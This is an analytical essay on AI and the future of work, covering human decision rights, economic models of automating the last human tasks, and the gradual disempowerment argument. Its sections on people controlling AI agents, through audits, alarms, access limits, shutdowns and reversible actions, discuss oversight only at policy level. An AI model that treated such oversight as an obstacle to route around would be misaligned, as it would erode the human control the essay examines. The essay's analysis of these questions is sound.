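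Garicano had conceded part of this in the essay, writing that AI could "in principle" acquire the standing to decide. But the corporate registries, professional licences and courts that give human managers this standing took centuries to build, and no equivalents exist for AI. Until they do, he concludes, some human will have to hold the residual decision rights.

This leaves open how long the wait will be. Extending an institution can be much faster than inventing one, and a legislature could change a liability rule in a single session. It also leaves open whether AI needs its own institutions, since companies can already own property, sign contracts and be sued. Suppose a building company has a human director who approves whatever its software proposes. The client has someone to sue and the owners have someone to fire, but the software decides about the wall. So Garicano's argument is a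 good argument for people keeping *formal* authority, at least for now. The director has *real* authority only if she knows enough to overrule the software and can bear the consequences of doing so.

A boss could have reason to disagree with the software's plan if people tell her things in confidence that they would never tell the software, as when a plumber tells her how much slack he has. This depends on whether people keep confiding in bosses more than in machines, and we can't learn that from the history of company law.

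Even if Garicano is right, most workers wouldn't hold this sort of authority. In the Markus' Academy summary, jobs based on authority, relationships and authenticity keep a double-digit share of work, but most careers are in the "messy middle", where bundling protects them. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* puts entrepreneurs, senior managers and people who rebuild organisations around new technology in the highest group. The last of these have to change tasks, pay and reporting lines at once, and can't test each change separately first.

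### Decisions that people think a human ought to make

The economist Daniel Susskind describes *moral limits* to automation where people believe a human ought to do a task, even if a machine would get better results. Common examples include sentencing a defendant and firing a weapon.

People give different reasons why humans ought to keep the deciding roles. Some think a machine can imitate moral judgement but can't exercise it. Others think only a person can bear responsibility, which is close to Garicano's point about having something to lose. The philosopher John Tasioulas sees a kind of solidarity when one person judges another, because both are capable of reason.

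Susskind also describes a broader moral task, telling a general-purpose AI system what to value. Whoever did this would influence far more than a judge does in sentencing one defendant. Most of the literature assumes that people should do it, but the last step in OpenAI's 2022 plan for research on how to do it was to train AI systems to do the research.

The strength of a moral limit depends on the reason behind it. If people want a human judge because she can explain her sentences, a machine that explains its sentences better removes that reason. Giving better explanations than people do may not be very hard. A doctor can justify a diagnosis from the textbook up to a point, but if the patient keeps asking, she'll usually appeal to instinct and experience. Only people who value the human process for its own sake have a reason that better AI can't remove, and Susskind expects AI to test their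 intuitions too. If human judges wrongly convicted 5 defendants in every 100 and a machine wrongly convicted 1, keeping the human judges would mean 4 more wrongful convictions per 100 defendants.

According to the moral argument, a person has to make the decision, not just sign it. If a judge reads out a sentence that software chose, there is someone to hold responsible, but nobody has exercised the judgement that the argument was meant to protect.

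### Jobs that consist of controlling AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a large part of ordinary work. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the economy over decades while people stayed in charge of them. Factory workers once did most of the physical labour, but many now monitor assembly lines, program robots and respond to breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor predict a similar change in cognitive work, with people spending more and more of their time specifying what AI should do and overseeing how it does it.

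They want people to keep control through audits, alarms, limits on what a system can access, automatic shutdowns and actions that people can reverse, rather than by approving each action. They think a person who has to approve each action usually ends up doing so without really checking, or else a competitor with fewer checks wins. Their approach partly solves the problem of the loan officer with 800 applications a day. She would set the rules and investigate the alarms, so her work would grow with the number of alarms, which could be far smaller than the number of loans. This works only if the alarms catch the bad loans.

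Narayanan updated the argument in a July 2026 conference talk, which the newsletter AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. He estimates that writing was about a third of the work, so if AI did it instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer would be only one and a half times as productive. He thinks the other two parts are, if anything, growing. He compares the change to a rowing boat becoming a ship, where the engine does the rowing and the crew specialise in deciding where to go and how to get there.

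The original essay argues that the market will mainly bring this about, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Narayanan has some evidence for that. His team tested models released over roughly two years and found that their accuracy had risen sharply, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. But if firms keep people in control because AI is unreliable, they'll have less reason to do so as it becomes more reliable. Narayanan hopes that it will, and that automation will then get easier. Paul Cheek already argues that companies lose ground by keeping humans in decisions that AI can make more efficiently, as MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks with AI* reports.

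So the forecast increasingly depends on people choosing to make it come true. In the talk, Narayanan calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is well behaved, and says that avoiding it will take policy and politics.

### The chief-executive analogy

Control doesn't require doing most of the work. If the parcel company doubles in size, its chief executive does an even smaller share of the tasks without losing any authority. Laurynas Adomaitis, of the Swedish research institute RISE, compares controlling AI to leading an organisation, where a leader can't read every email but can still decide on the basis of patterns, signals and experience. If people can run AI agents this way, they can stay in control even with a very small share of the tasks.

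A person might remain chief executive even if AI could do the job better. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI*, reports that Altman predicted AI would soon run OpenAI better than "certainly me". On Garicano's account, Altman could still keep the position, because part of its purpose is to have someone who answers for the results.

But there are two quite different chief executives here. In Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a world where nobody can run a competitive company without AI advice, and perhaps one where people are "CEOs on paper" who must let AI make all the decisions because every rival does. Narayanan replies that "we're definitely headed for that world", and compares it to running a company without the internet. The comparison fits a chief executive who needs advice. It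 doesn't fit one who can't afford to reject it, since the internet has never set a company's strategy. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes Narayanan to mean the second kind and asks what is normal about that. (Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that "normal" never meant mundane or predictable.)

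Which kind she is depends a lot on her subordinates. A human chief executive can delegate almost everything because she can usually understand the people under her, replace them and hold them to account.

The first issue is understanding. She can ask a division head why he wants a new warehouse, compare his answer with the finance department's, and make a fair guess at his motives. Agents are often harder to question. Unger and Narayanan write in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026) that developers mostly judge agents by their final output, and that the steps in between may be hidden or too unlike human work to follow. Unger and Narayanan want "white box" agents that show their sources, assumptions and methods. Programming is closer to this because agents write source code that an engineer can read and change. If they produced only finished programs, the engineer could do little more than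 accept or reject them. Building similar agents for law or medicine would require detailed records of how people do that work, and few such records are public.

Replacing an AI agent is in some ways easier than replacing a person, because an agent has no notice period and no allies on the board. But if every department runs on the same model, a new copy is likely to make the same mistakes, and a second copy's opinion may not help much. Whoever replaces the agent also needs another way to get the work done in the meantime. Narayanan warns of a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and lose what little skill they had. He is talking about his own research habits, but a whole department could lose its skills in the same way.

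Accountability is the hardest condition to meet. Garicano argues that AI can't hold authority because nobody can sue it or make it suffer for a bad decision. But a chief executive relies on the same threats to keep her managers honest. If those threats don't work on an AI in her job, they don't work on the AI agents that report to her either, and she would be liable for the conduct of subordinates she couldn't deter.

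She could still restrict what the agents can access, set alarms and make their actions reversible, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends. That is closer to how an engineer controls a chemical plant than to how an executive controls her staff. It may work well, but the long record of people successfully managing other people isn't much evidence that it will.

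## The case that the last human tasks will be automated too

AI may also learn to do the work of the engineer who sets the alarms in a chemical plant. If it does, people lose both the bottleneck tasks that made them valuable and the work of overseeing the machines. Economists disagree about whether the number of tasks left to people will level off or fall to zero. Much of the disagreement comes from their models' different assumptions about the hardest human tasks and how quickly firms can build machines.

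The share of tasks done by humans, labour's share of income, and wages can move in different directions. The human share of tasks can fall to zero while labour still receives more than half of income, and wages can rise for decades while labour's share of income falls.

### Whether there is a hardest task

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a person can. They rank tasks by complexity, which they would measure by the amount of computation a machine needs. Adding up a spreadsheet is near the bottom, while walking over rough ground, which people find easy, is much higher. Machines can do any task below a certain frontier in this ranking, and only people can do the tasks above it. The frontier moves up as computing improves.

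The human brain can do only so much computation, so there may be a hardest task that people can do. The distribution of task complexity is then *bounded*, and the automation frontier reaches the hardest task in a finite time. If complexity has no upper limit, some tasks always lie beyond the frontier, and the outcome depends on how many. If the distribution has a thick tail, many tasks are very complex, so the share left to people shrinks slowly.

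Wages can collapse before every task is automated. Output requires all the tasks, and doing more of one hardly makes up for doing less of another. Early automation therefore helps workers by freeing them to do more of the remaining tasks. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to one of their examples, in which the economy has ten units of machinery for each unit of labour. Output and wages are shown as multiples of their levels without automation.

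| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

In this model, wages rise to almost seven times their starting level and then fall 85 percent from that peak, all before machines can do 91 percent of the tasks. Only people can do the other 9 percent, but the whole workforce has crowded into those tasks, and each one now gets as much labour as each automated task gets machinery. An extra worker is therefore worth no more than an extra machine. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, workers who concentrate on fewer tasks do them better and become more valuable. Here they only do more of each task, until the remaining tasks are no longer in short supply.

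#### A race with the supply of machines

The table holds the amount of machinery fixed. In practice firms would build more, which makes labour scarce again, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh work out who wins when the tail is unbounded and the share of tasks beyond the frontier shrinks by a constant percentage each year. With the values from their simulations, the results are:

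- If the share shrinks by 1 percent a year, wages and output both grow by 2 percent, and the labour share settles at about 57 percent.
- If it shrinks by 12 percent a year, wages grow by 12 percent and output by 18 percent. Workers get steadily richer, but their share of income heads to zero. (The paper has the labour share converging to one here, which must be a slip, since wages that grow more slowly than output can't end up as all of it.)
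- If it shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, investment can't keep up. Wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there.

The human task share goes to zero in all three cases. In the first, people still receive more than half of all income.

In the bounded simulations, wages collapse however much people save. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the 20 years end. If it takes five, they collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of harder tasks. In that case, wages collapse early but start to recover around the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make labour scarce again. A crash in wages would therefore not show that the last human tasks were about to be automated.

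#### Which kind of tail we have

Historically, people have kept finding new work, which seems to favour the unbounded case. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* quotes the economist Phil Trammell as saying that many people now do narrow versions of the work of a "scribe" or a "philosopher", jobs that once made up less than 1 percent of tasks.

Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Prompt engineering is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If AI masters those abilities, it can also do the next job that combines them.

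I doubt that a finite brain could supply an endless series of harder tasks. But Korinek and Suh suggest that the tail could instead consist of tasks society refuses to automate even though it could, perhaps including the work of priests and judges. They find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even after AI can do everything. The optimistic case would then depend on which jobs people choose to reserve for humans, and on whether they keep doing so as the lost output grows.

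### Pay as the price of replacement compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all valuable work given enough compute, and that compute will grow without limit. He then asks which work AI would actually do.

He defines *bottleneck work* as work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, and whose value soars if it doesn't. His examples include producing energy, managing logistics, advancing science and making decisions. *Supplementary work* can stay at the same level without holding up growth. Hospitality, crafts, customer support and judicial work might be examples. He proves that AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and that people keep only some supplementary work to themselves.

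Restrepo calls these lists illustrative, but they include decision making in the work that AI takes on, which is awkward for anyone who expects people to keep the deciding roles. A judge may keep her work, but only because the economy can grow without more of it.

Comparative advantage doesn't prevent the last human tasks from being automated. The doctor in the earlier example kept her patients because AI was worth more in engineering. But if AI did only engineering and people did only medicine, engineering would keep expanding as compute grew, while medicine stayed the same size. Eventually, another unit of compute would be worth more in medicine, and AI would do both. Trade theory allows for the same outcome. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may make both goods, and its costs then set their relative price.

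From then on, a worker's pay depends on how much compute it would take to replace her. Suppose it would take one unit, which produces $50,000 of output a year. Her wage is then $50,000, however rich the economy gets. If there are 100 workers and 100 units of compute, the workers receive half of all income. With 10,000 units of compute, they receive about 1 percent, though their wage is the same. People doing supplementary work that AI does not do earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise automating their work would be profitable.

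Restrepo's figures for computing power suggest that this limit could be some way off. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹. At the lower figure, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second, so the world's computing power would have to grow 80,000-fold, or double about 16 times, to match them. At the higher figure, it would have to double about 23 times. The limit is closer if AI needs much less computation than a brain does for the same work, which it may.

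#### Where the fall in wages starts from

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AGI, as long as compute and labour are the only scarce resources. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and earn what they earned before.

This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse because the two use different starting points. In the table above, the wage rises from 1 to almost 7, then falls back to 1. Restrepo compares the end with an economy in which people do all the work. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 61 percent of tasks already automated, so their workers can lose earlier gains without contradicting Restrepo's result. The need for land or minerals could leave workers worse off, since the zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

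How automation affects a worker's pay depends largely on what has been holding it back. If compute is scarce, AI takes over her tasks gradually and her pay changes smoothly. If nobody knows how to automate her last task, she may earn a large premium until somebody works it out. For example, she might earn $300 for an hour of work that $80 of compute could do if the right model existed. Once that model exists, her pay drops to $80 an hour. The high value of the last task in the O-ring models is a premium of this kind.

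Restrepo's title refers to whether the economy needs human workers, not to what they are paid. If half of us stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed". Workers in that world could still refuse a task, but everyone else would lose only the compute needed to do it without them.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) challenges the assumption that AI will be able to do everything. Suppose one essential kind of physical work can never be automated, and output combines cognitive and physical work in the Cobb–Douglas form, in which each input always receives a fixed share of income. If physical work's share is 30 percent, labour will always receive 30 percent, however much compute there is. The conclusion follows, but it is a strong assumption that robots will never be able to do this work, and the fixed share comes from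 the choice of formula.

### The reward for removing a bottleneck

Restrepo assumes that AI will master every task. Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, gives a reason to expect firms to keep trying to automate the remaining tasks. Nottingham credits him with the idea of *endogenous automation*, that high wages for human work give firms an incentive to automate it.

As a human task becomes more valuable, automating it becomes more profitable, so the last human task would be the best target for automation. Suppose automating a task would take $5 billion of research, and the machines would then cost nothing to run. If employers spend $100 million a year on the people who do the task, the research would take 50 years to pay for itself. Now suppose AI makes everything around the task so cheap that the task becomes a bottleneck, and employers spend $5 billion a year on it.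 The research would then pay for itself in one year.

The reward for automating a task depends on total spending on the workers who do it rather than their hourly pay. Fifty specialists who earn $2 million each cost $100 million in total, so a small group could stay very well paid for a long time without attracting a serious attempt to replace them. The reward also shrinks if wages fall, so people may keep doing some tasks because their labor is cheap.

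Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) compares labour with Coca-Cola. Americans came to drink several times as much soda, but the original Coca-Cola's share of sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent, because soda's profits led other companies to invent substitutes. This happened even though the Coca-Cola Company controls the supply of its original drink, which puts it in a stronger position than workers. The essay acknowledges that labour has been the great exception to this pattern so far, and attributes this to how much more capable human minds and hands were than anything else available.

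#### Training one's replacement

Workers may also help to automate their tasks by doing them. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which every task produces data as a by-product, and the data makes machines better at that task. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the economy needs a lot of the work that machines are still bad at. People do that work, and the data it produces helps machines catch up. In this model, complementarity between tasks therefore leads to full automation and stagnant wages, whereas in the O-ring models it protects the last human task.

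If tasks substitute for one another more easily and extra data soon stops helping, firms concentrate their machines on the tasks they already have data for. People keep doing the rest, and their wages grow without limit. This no longer holds if data from one task helps with another, and data from that task helps with a third, in a chain that connects the whole economy.

If the stock of capital is fixed, full automation is slow in the model because the human share of tasks falls as a power law. For example, a share that fell in proportion to 1/time and reached 10 percent after 10 years would take 100 years to reach 1 percent, while one that reached 10 percent at the same time by falling a constant percentage each year would take 20. People could therefore still be doing some tasks after everyone now working has retired, even if the human share is heading toward zero.

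#### Work that people want a person to do

Substitutes are hard to invent when customers are paying for a human to provide the service. Forethought illustrates how much of spending such services could take, using a hypothetical consumer who gets up to 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 from human services. The supply of human services stays fixed at one unit while the supply of machine-made goods grows. Human services take 12 percent of spending when there are 2 units of machine-made goods, 52 percent when there are 5, and 99 percent when there are 10. The share rises because the consumer eventually has so many machine-made goods that another adds almost no satisfaction, but would still value more human services, such as another concert.

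The essay nevertheless concludes that the labour share will probably fall towards zero. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend all their money on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive a negligible share of spending, because people invented new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. People also have limited time. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, they might skip a human concert even if it were free, because going would mean missing something better.

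Alex Imas is less willing to predict the outcome. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print by a person than for one by AI. When they learned that there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print but the same for the AI one. Imas thinks they were paying for a connection with the artist. The size of this sector is a guess until there is similar data for ordinary jobs. Imas wants to know, for example, what patients would pay to have a doctor deliver a diagnosis that AI had made.

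### Giving AI a step at which people are better

All of these arguments assume that the last tasks will be automated only once AI is good enough, or cheap enough, at them. Firms may hand some of these tasks to AI sooner to avoid extra checks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* points out that a run of AI steps needs only one check, at the end, and that a human step in the middle adds another.

Suppose an analyst fetches data, cleans it and drafts a report. Fetching and drafting take her 30 minutes each by hand, and cleaning takes 10. AI can do a step without taking any of her time, but she spends 12 minutes checking each result she receives. If the result is wrong, the AI starts again and she checks again. The AI succeeds 90 percent of the time at fetching and drafting and 60 percent of the time at cleaning.

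On its own, cleaning clearly belongs to her. It takes her 10 minutes by hand, compared with an average of 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 minutes of checking if AI does it. But the whole job looks different:

| Arrangement | Average human time |
|---|---|
| She does everything | 70 minutes |
| AI fetches, she cleans, AI drafts | 13.3 + 10 + 13.3 = 36.7 minutes |
| AI does all three, she checks the report | 12 ÷ (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9) = 24.7 minutes |

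The firm gives all three steps to AI, although the human worker is twice as good at cleaning as AI. It would do this even if AI succeeded at cleaning only 41 percent of the time.

The example assumes that checking a report takes 12 minutes whether AI did one step or three, and that she always notices a mistake. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* makes the first assumption too. If she needed 18 minutes to check a report whose data she had never seen, the third arrangement would take 37 minutes and she would keep cleaning the data herself. Whether the middle step stays human therefore depends on how thorough a check the firm requires, and a firm that accepts a quick look will automate more.

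To test whether AI use follows this pattern, the paper combines ratings of which tasks AI can do with Anthropic data on which tasks it already does. The order of the steps comes from a business-process handbook and, for a wider range of occupations, from a language model. The steps AI does are next to each other far more often than they would be by chance. AI is more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring steps. When the steps that suit AI are scattered through a workflow, AI does fewer of them.

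These findings fit the theory, but neighbouring steps also tend to have other things in common, such as using the same files. The evidence doesn't show how often firms automate a step that a person would have done better.

### A smaller share and higher pay

In almost any economic model, full automation would greatly raise output and greatly lower the labour share. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* points out that, because pay is the product of the two, we can't tell from theory alone whether wages would rise or fall.

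In the main calibration of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), 10 percent more AI raises output by about 1.38 percent and wages by about 0.35 percent. Workers are slightly better off, but the owners of AI gain more, so the labour share falls by about 1 percent.

Something similar may already have happened in the United States, where the labour share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that this decline accounted for about 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They estimate that the automation behind it raised output by more than enough to make up for labour's smaller share.

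Their estimate assumes competitive markets. If the labour share fell because large firms gained the power to charge more or pay less, the fall would have reduced wages. Imas told Patel that economists disagree about whether it fell at all, because the accounting rules changed over the period.

#### High pay in the jobs that survive

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, examine what happens to labour income close to full automation. In their production formula, human labour *L* enters through the term

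(1 − β) × a^θ × L^ρ.

β is the share of tasks that AI does, *a* measures how much AI helps people with the tasks they keep, θ determines how much difference that help makes, and ρ reflects how easily AI labour replaces human labour. As automation advances, 1 − β shrinks and a^θ grows. If β rises from 90 to 99 percent, 1 − β falls from 0.10 to 0.01, and a^θ would have to grow tenfold to keep the term the same. Total labour income also depends on how fast the rest of the economy grows, so it need not fall, but AI's help has to keep increasing as the tasks run out.

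Pay per job can hold steady or rise while total labour income falls. In their benchmark case, automation shrinks total labour income and the number of human jobs by the same factor, so pay per job stays the same. If 100 people earn $50,000 each and automation leaves 10 people who earn $100,000 each, average pay has doubled while total labour income has fallen by 80 percent. Anyone who looked only at the people still employed would conclude that the last human tasks were gaining in value, which would be true only for those 10 people.

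Edhan and Hellman focus mainly on who finances automation. Today, workers' savings help to finance it. At a point they call *breakaway*, the savings of those who own machines and AI are enough to finance further automation, so it no longer depends on workers' savings either.

### How fast the frontier is moving

The Remote Labor Index comes closer than most benchmarks to measuring Korinek and Suh's frontier directly. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that people have been paid to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about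 21 percent.

A score of 41.3 percent doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3 percent of the tasks in the economy. The index can understate how many tasks AI can do, because an agent that gets nine parts of a project right and ruins the tenth scores nothing for that project. But the index also leaves out nursing, plumbing and other work that people can't do remotely. Its projects start after a client has decided what to commission, so the score is little evidence of whether AI could choose which projects are worth doing. The index measures the quality of the work, but firms also care about the cost of compute and checking.

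The improvement still greatly reduces the time spent checking. Suppose a client needs an hour to check each project and throws away the failures. At a 2.5 percent success rate, she would spend 40 hours checking, on average, for each usable result, and would do better to hire a freelancer for the week. At 41.3 percent, she would spend less than two and a half hours.

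## The case for gradual disempowerment

A client who can get a usable project out of AI in an afternoon no longer has to keep her freelancer happy. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that companies and governments could similarly lose their reasons to keep whole populations happy, even if no AI system seeks power. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published a version of the paper later that year as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

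### The argument in six steps

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way by two means. *Explicit* means include voting and choosing what to buy. The *implicit* means is that these systems can't run without human work and thought, so whoever runs them has to take some account of people.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both means get weaker.
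4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one makes losses in the others more likely.
6. If the losses build up together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The implicit means is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. Kings who never held elections still needed peasants to harvest crops and soldiers to obey orders. A modern government needs people who earn enough to pay tax, which gives it a reason to build schools even if its ministers don't care about children. A company needs customers with money, and staff who won't quit or talk to journalists.

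A video app that earns money by keeping people watching illustrates the fourth step. Human editors who pursue that aim get tired, and some have scruples, whereas an AI system can pursue it for each viewer separately at any hour.

The lay summary of *Position* illustrates the fifth step with companies that profit from replacing people and can spend those profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues add that a remedy in one system can shift the burden to another. Suppose a country taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. That makes up for the lost wages, but everyone then relies on the state to keep paying, even though it no longer depends on their work.

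### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, although they may be richer and better served than anyone alive today. An example would be a state that provided excellent hospitals but ignored its voters. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer count on getting what they need, as would happen if the state stopped protecting them at all.

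People can become much richer in absolute terms while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the law lets AI systems own property, and they start with 1 percent of the world's wealth while people have 99 percent. If human wealth grows by 5 percent a year and AI-owned wealth by 8 percent, the two are equal after about 163 years. By then people are more than 2,800 times as rich as they were, but AI systems own half of the world's wealth. If the rent on the land that feeds one person has risen by 6 percent a year, food takes up almost five times as large a share of that person's wealth as it did at the start. If these rates continued long enough, people would be unable to afford food even though their wealth was still growing.

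A relative loss can also be permanent without becoming absolute. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. People could be comfortable but have no way to reset those goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and every realistic means of getting it back.

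### How much human work is enough

Step 3 can be read in two ways, which differ on how much influence people keep if their role becomes small. On a *graded* reading, influence shrinks along with people's role, so halving the labour share roughly halves their influence. On a *threshold* reading, people keep their influence until the system can do without them.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument about incentives, and their work contains both the threshold and the graded reading. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to the oil or minerals that can leave a country with a rich government and neglected citizens. According to a summary of the paper, which gives the threshold reading, AI will "remove the need for regular people in our economy", after which powerful actors have no incentive to care about them. Laine's earlier essay, *By default, capital will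 matter more than ever after AGI*, gives the graded reading, in which AI shifts the *relative* importance of human and other inputs and so reduces the incentive to care about people. Drago and Laine expect the curse to begin when AI is better and cheaper at *most* economic activity, and the outcome to be locked in one to five years later unless people act to prevent it, which they think is possible.

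The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson doubt that democracy would stay stable once labour was no longer scarce. Scarce labour spreads income widely because almost everyone has some to sell, which has never been true of land or shares.

However, people's share of tasks or income doesn't measure how much anyone needs them. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays people 50, and machines could do all of their work for 5 percent more. If everyone stopped working, employers would save 50 in wages and spend 52.5 on machines, for a net loss of 2.5. In a second economy that also produces 100, people earn only 10, but they do a task that all output needs and that nothing else can do. If they stopped, everyone else would lose the other 90. The threat to stop working is therefore worth 36 times as much in the second economy, even though the labour share there is only a fifth as high.

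Refusing to work is only one of the ways in which people influence institutions, and a bottleneck task doesn't help with all of them.

| Source of influence | What it depends on | What a surviving bottleneck task does for it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to work | What it costs others to do without the people who refuse | Keeps it strong, if those people can act together |
| Paying tax | How much revenue would stop if people stopped working | Keeps it strong, even if wages are a small part of what the state taxes |
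| Spending | People's share of all spending | Helps only through the wages it pays |
| Objecting from inside an organisation | Whether the act in question passes through human hands | Helps only with acts that involve that task |
| Refusing to use force | Whether rulers can coerce people without human soldiers and police | Nothing, unless the task is part of the coercion |

Only spending comes close to a proportional rule, and it depends on people's total income, including what they earn as owners. Force is closest to a threshold, because a ruler with enough obedient machines doesn't need soldiers. The first two rows depend on how much would be lost by doing without people. That loss can stay large while the labour share falls, then drop all at once when somebody automates the last task. Some of the disempowerment in an economy with a human bottleneck could therefore be quite sudden.

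The number of people the bottleneck needs also matters. Kulveit and colleagues support their account of the state with the example of *rentier states*, which live largely on income from oil or other resources and have less reason to tax their citizens or listen to them. An oil field needs some human workers, but not many, and a government can hire them abroad, so most citizens gain no influence from that work. If AI leaves a bottleneck that 2% of the population can handle, rulers have to keep that 2% content, but not necessarily everyone else.

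Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and still is. That fits the idea that institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them, at least for half a century. But Norway still needs its nurses, engineers and taxpayers, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its people.

### Steering as an owner

The main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* to the economic part of the argument is that people who don't work may still own things. If AI does all the work and people own the AI, then all income goes to people. Even if AI systems earned wages, they would be so easy to copy that competition would push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Competition also wouldn't force owners to give away their wealth, because an owner could tell her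 AI systems to make as much money as possible, never check on them, and keep the proceeds.

But some people own far more than others. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) uses the Gini coefficient to describe who would get the income if machines did all the work. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house adds nothing to the output of an automated factory.

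The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. *Capital in the 22nd Century* puts the Gini after full automation at about 0.95, even if everyone then saves at the same rate and earns the same return. In practice the rich save more and earn higher returns, partly because small investors can't buy into the private companies that grow fastest. Such companies held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Because returns compound, a family that earns 8 percent a year for a century ends up with about 17 times as much as one that started with the same wealth and earned 5 percent.

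This spiral requires full automation. While production still depends on people, each extra machine makes workers scarcer, which raises wages and lowers the return on the next machine. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht points out that firms have found it hard to substitute capital for labour, though he thinks it plausible that robots will make it easy. So if some essential task still needed people, that would help keep income spread out, as long as many people could do it.

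Defenders of the disempowerment argument reply that owning something is different from controlling it. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, gave two historical examples in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, but the Industrial Revolution created a huge new source of wealth that mostly went to other people. Kings who once owned everything became figureheads.

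The aristocrats lost ground because they owned the old kind of wealth, while people who owned the new kind did very well, so their decline is a better warning to homeowners than to shareholders in AI companies. The kings support Duvenaud's argument better, because they lost power to people who raised money and ran the government on their behalf. If AI systems do that work for the owners of capital, the owners could become figureheads too. But the kings' subordinates had ambitions of their own, so the comparison works only if AI systems, or whoever builds and maintains them, also have aims that differ from the owners'.

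In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author writes, "I have very little sense of what my current stocks are doing". A critic agrees, but replies that companies still mostly serve their shareholders, who get the profits and can spend them on whatever they like. The critic is right that owners can get rich without knowing what their companies do, but such owners have much less control over how the companies make their money. A shareholder who sees only the returns will notice if the company loses money, but not if it makes money by misleading its customers.

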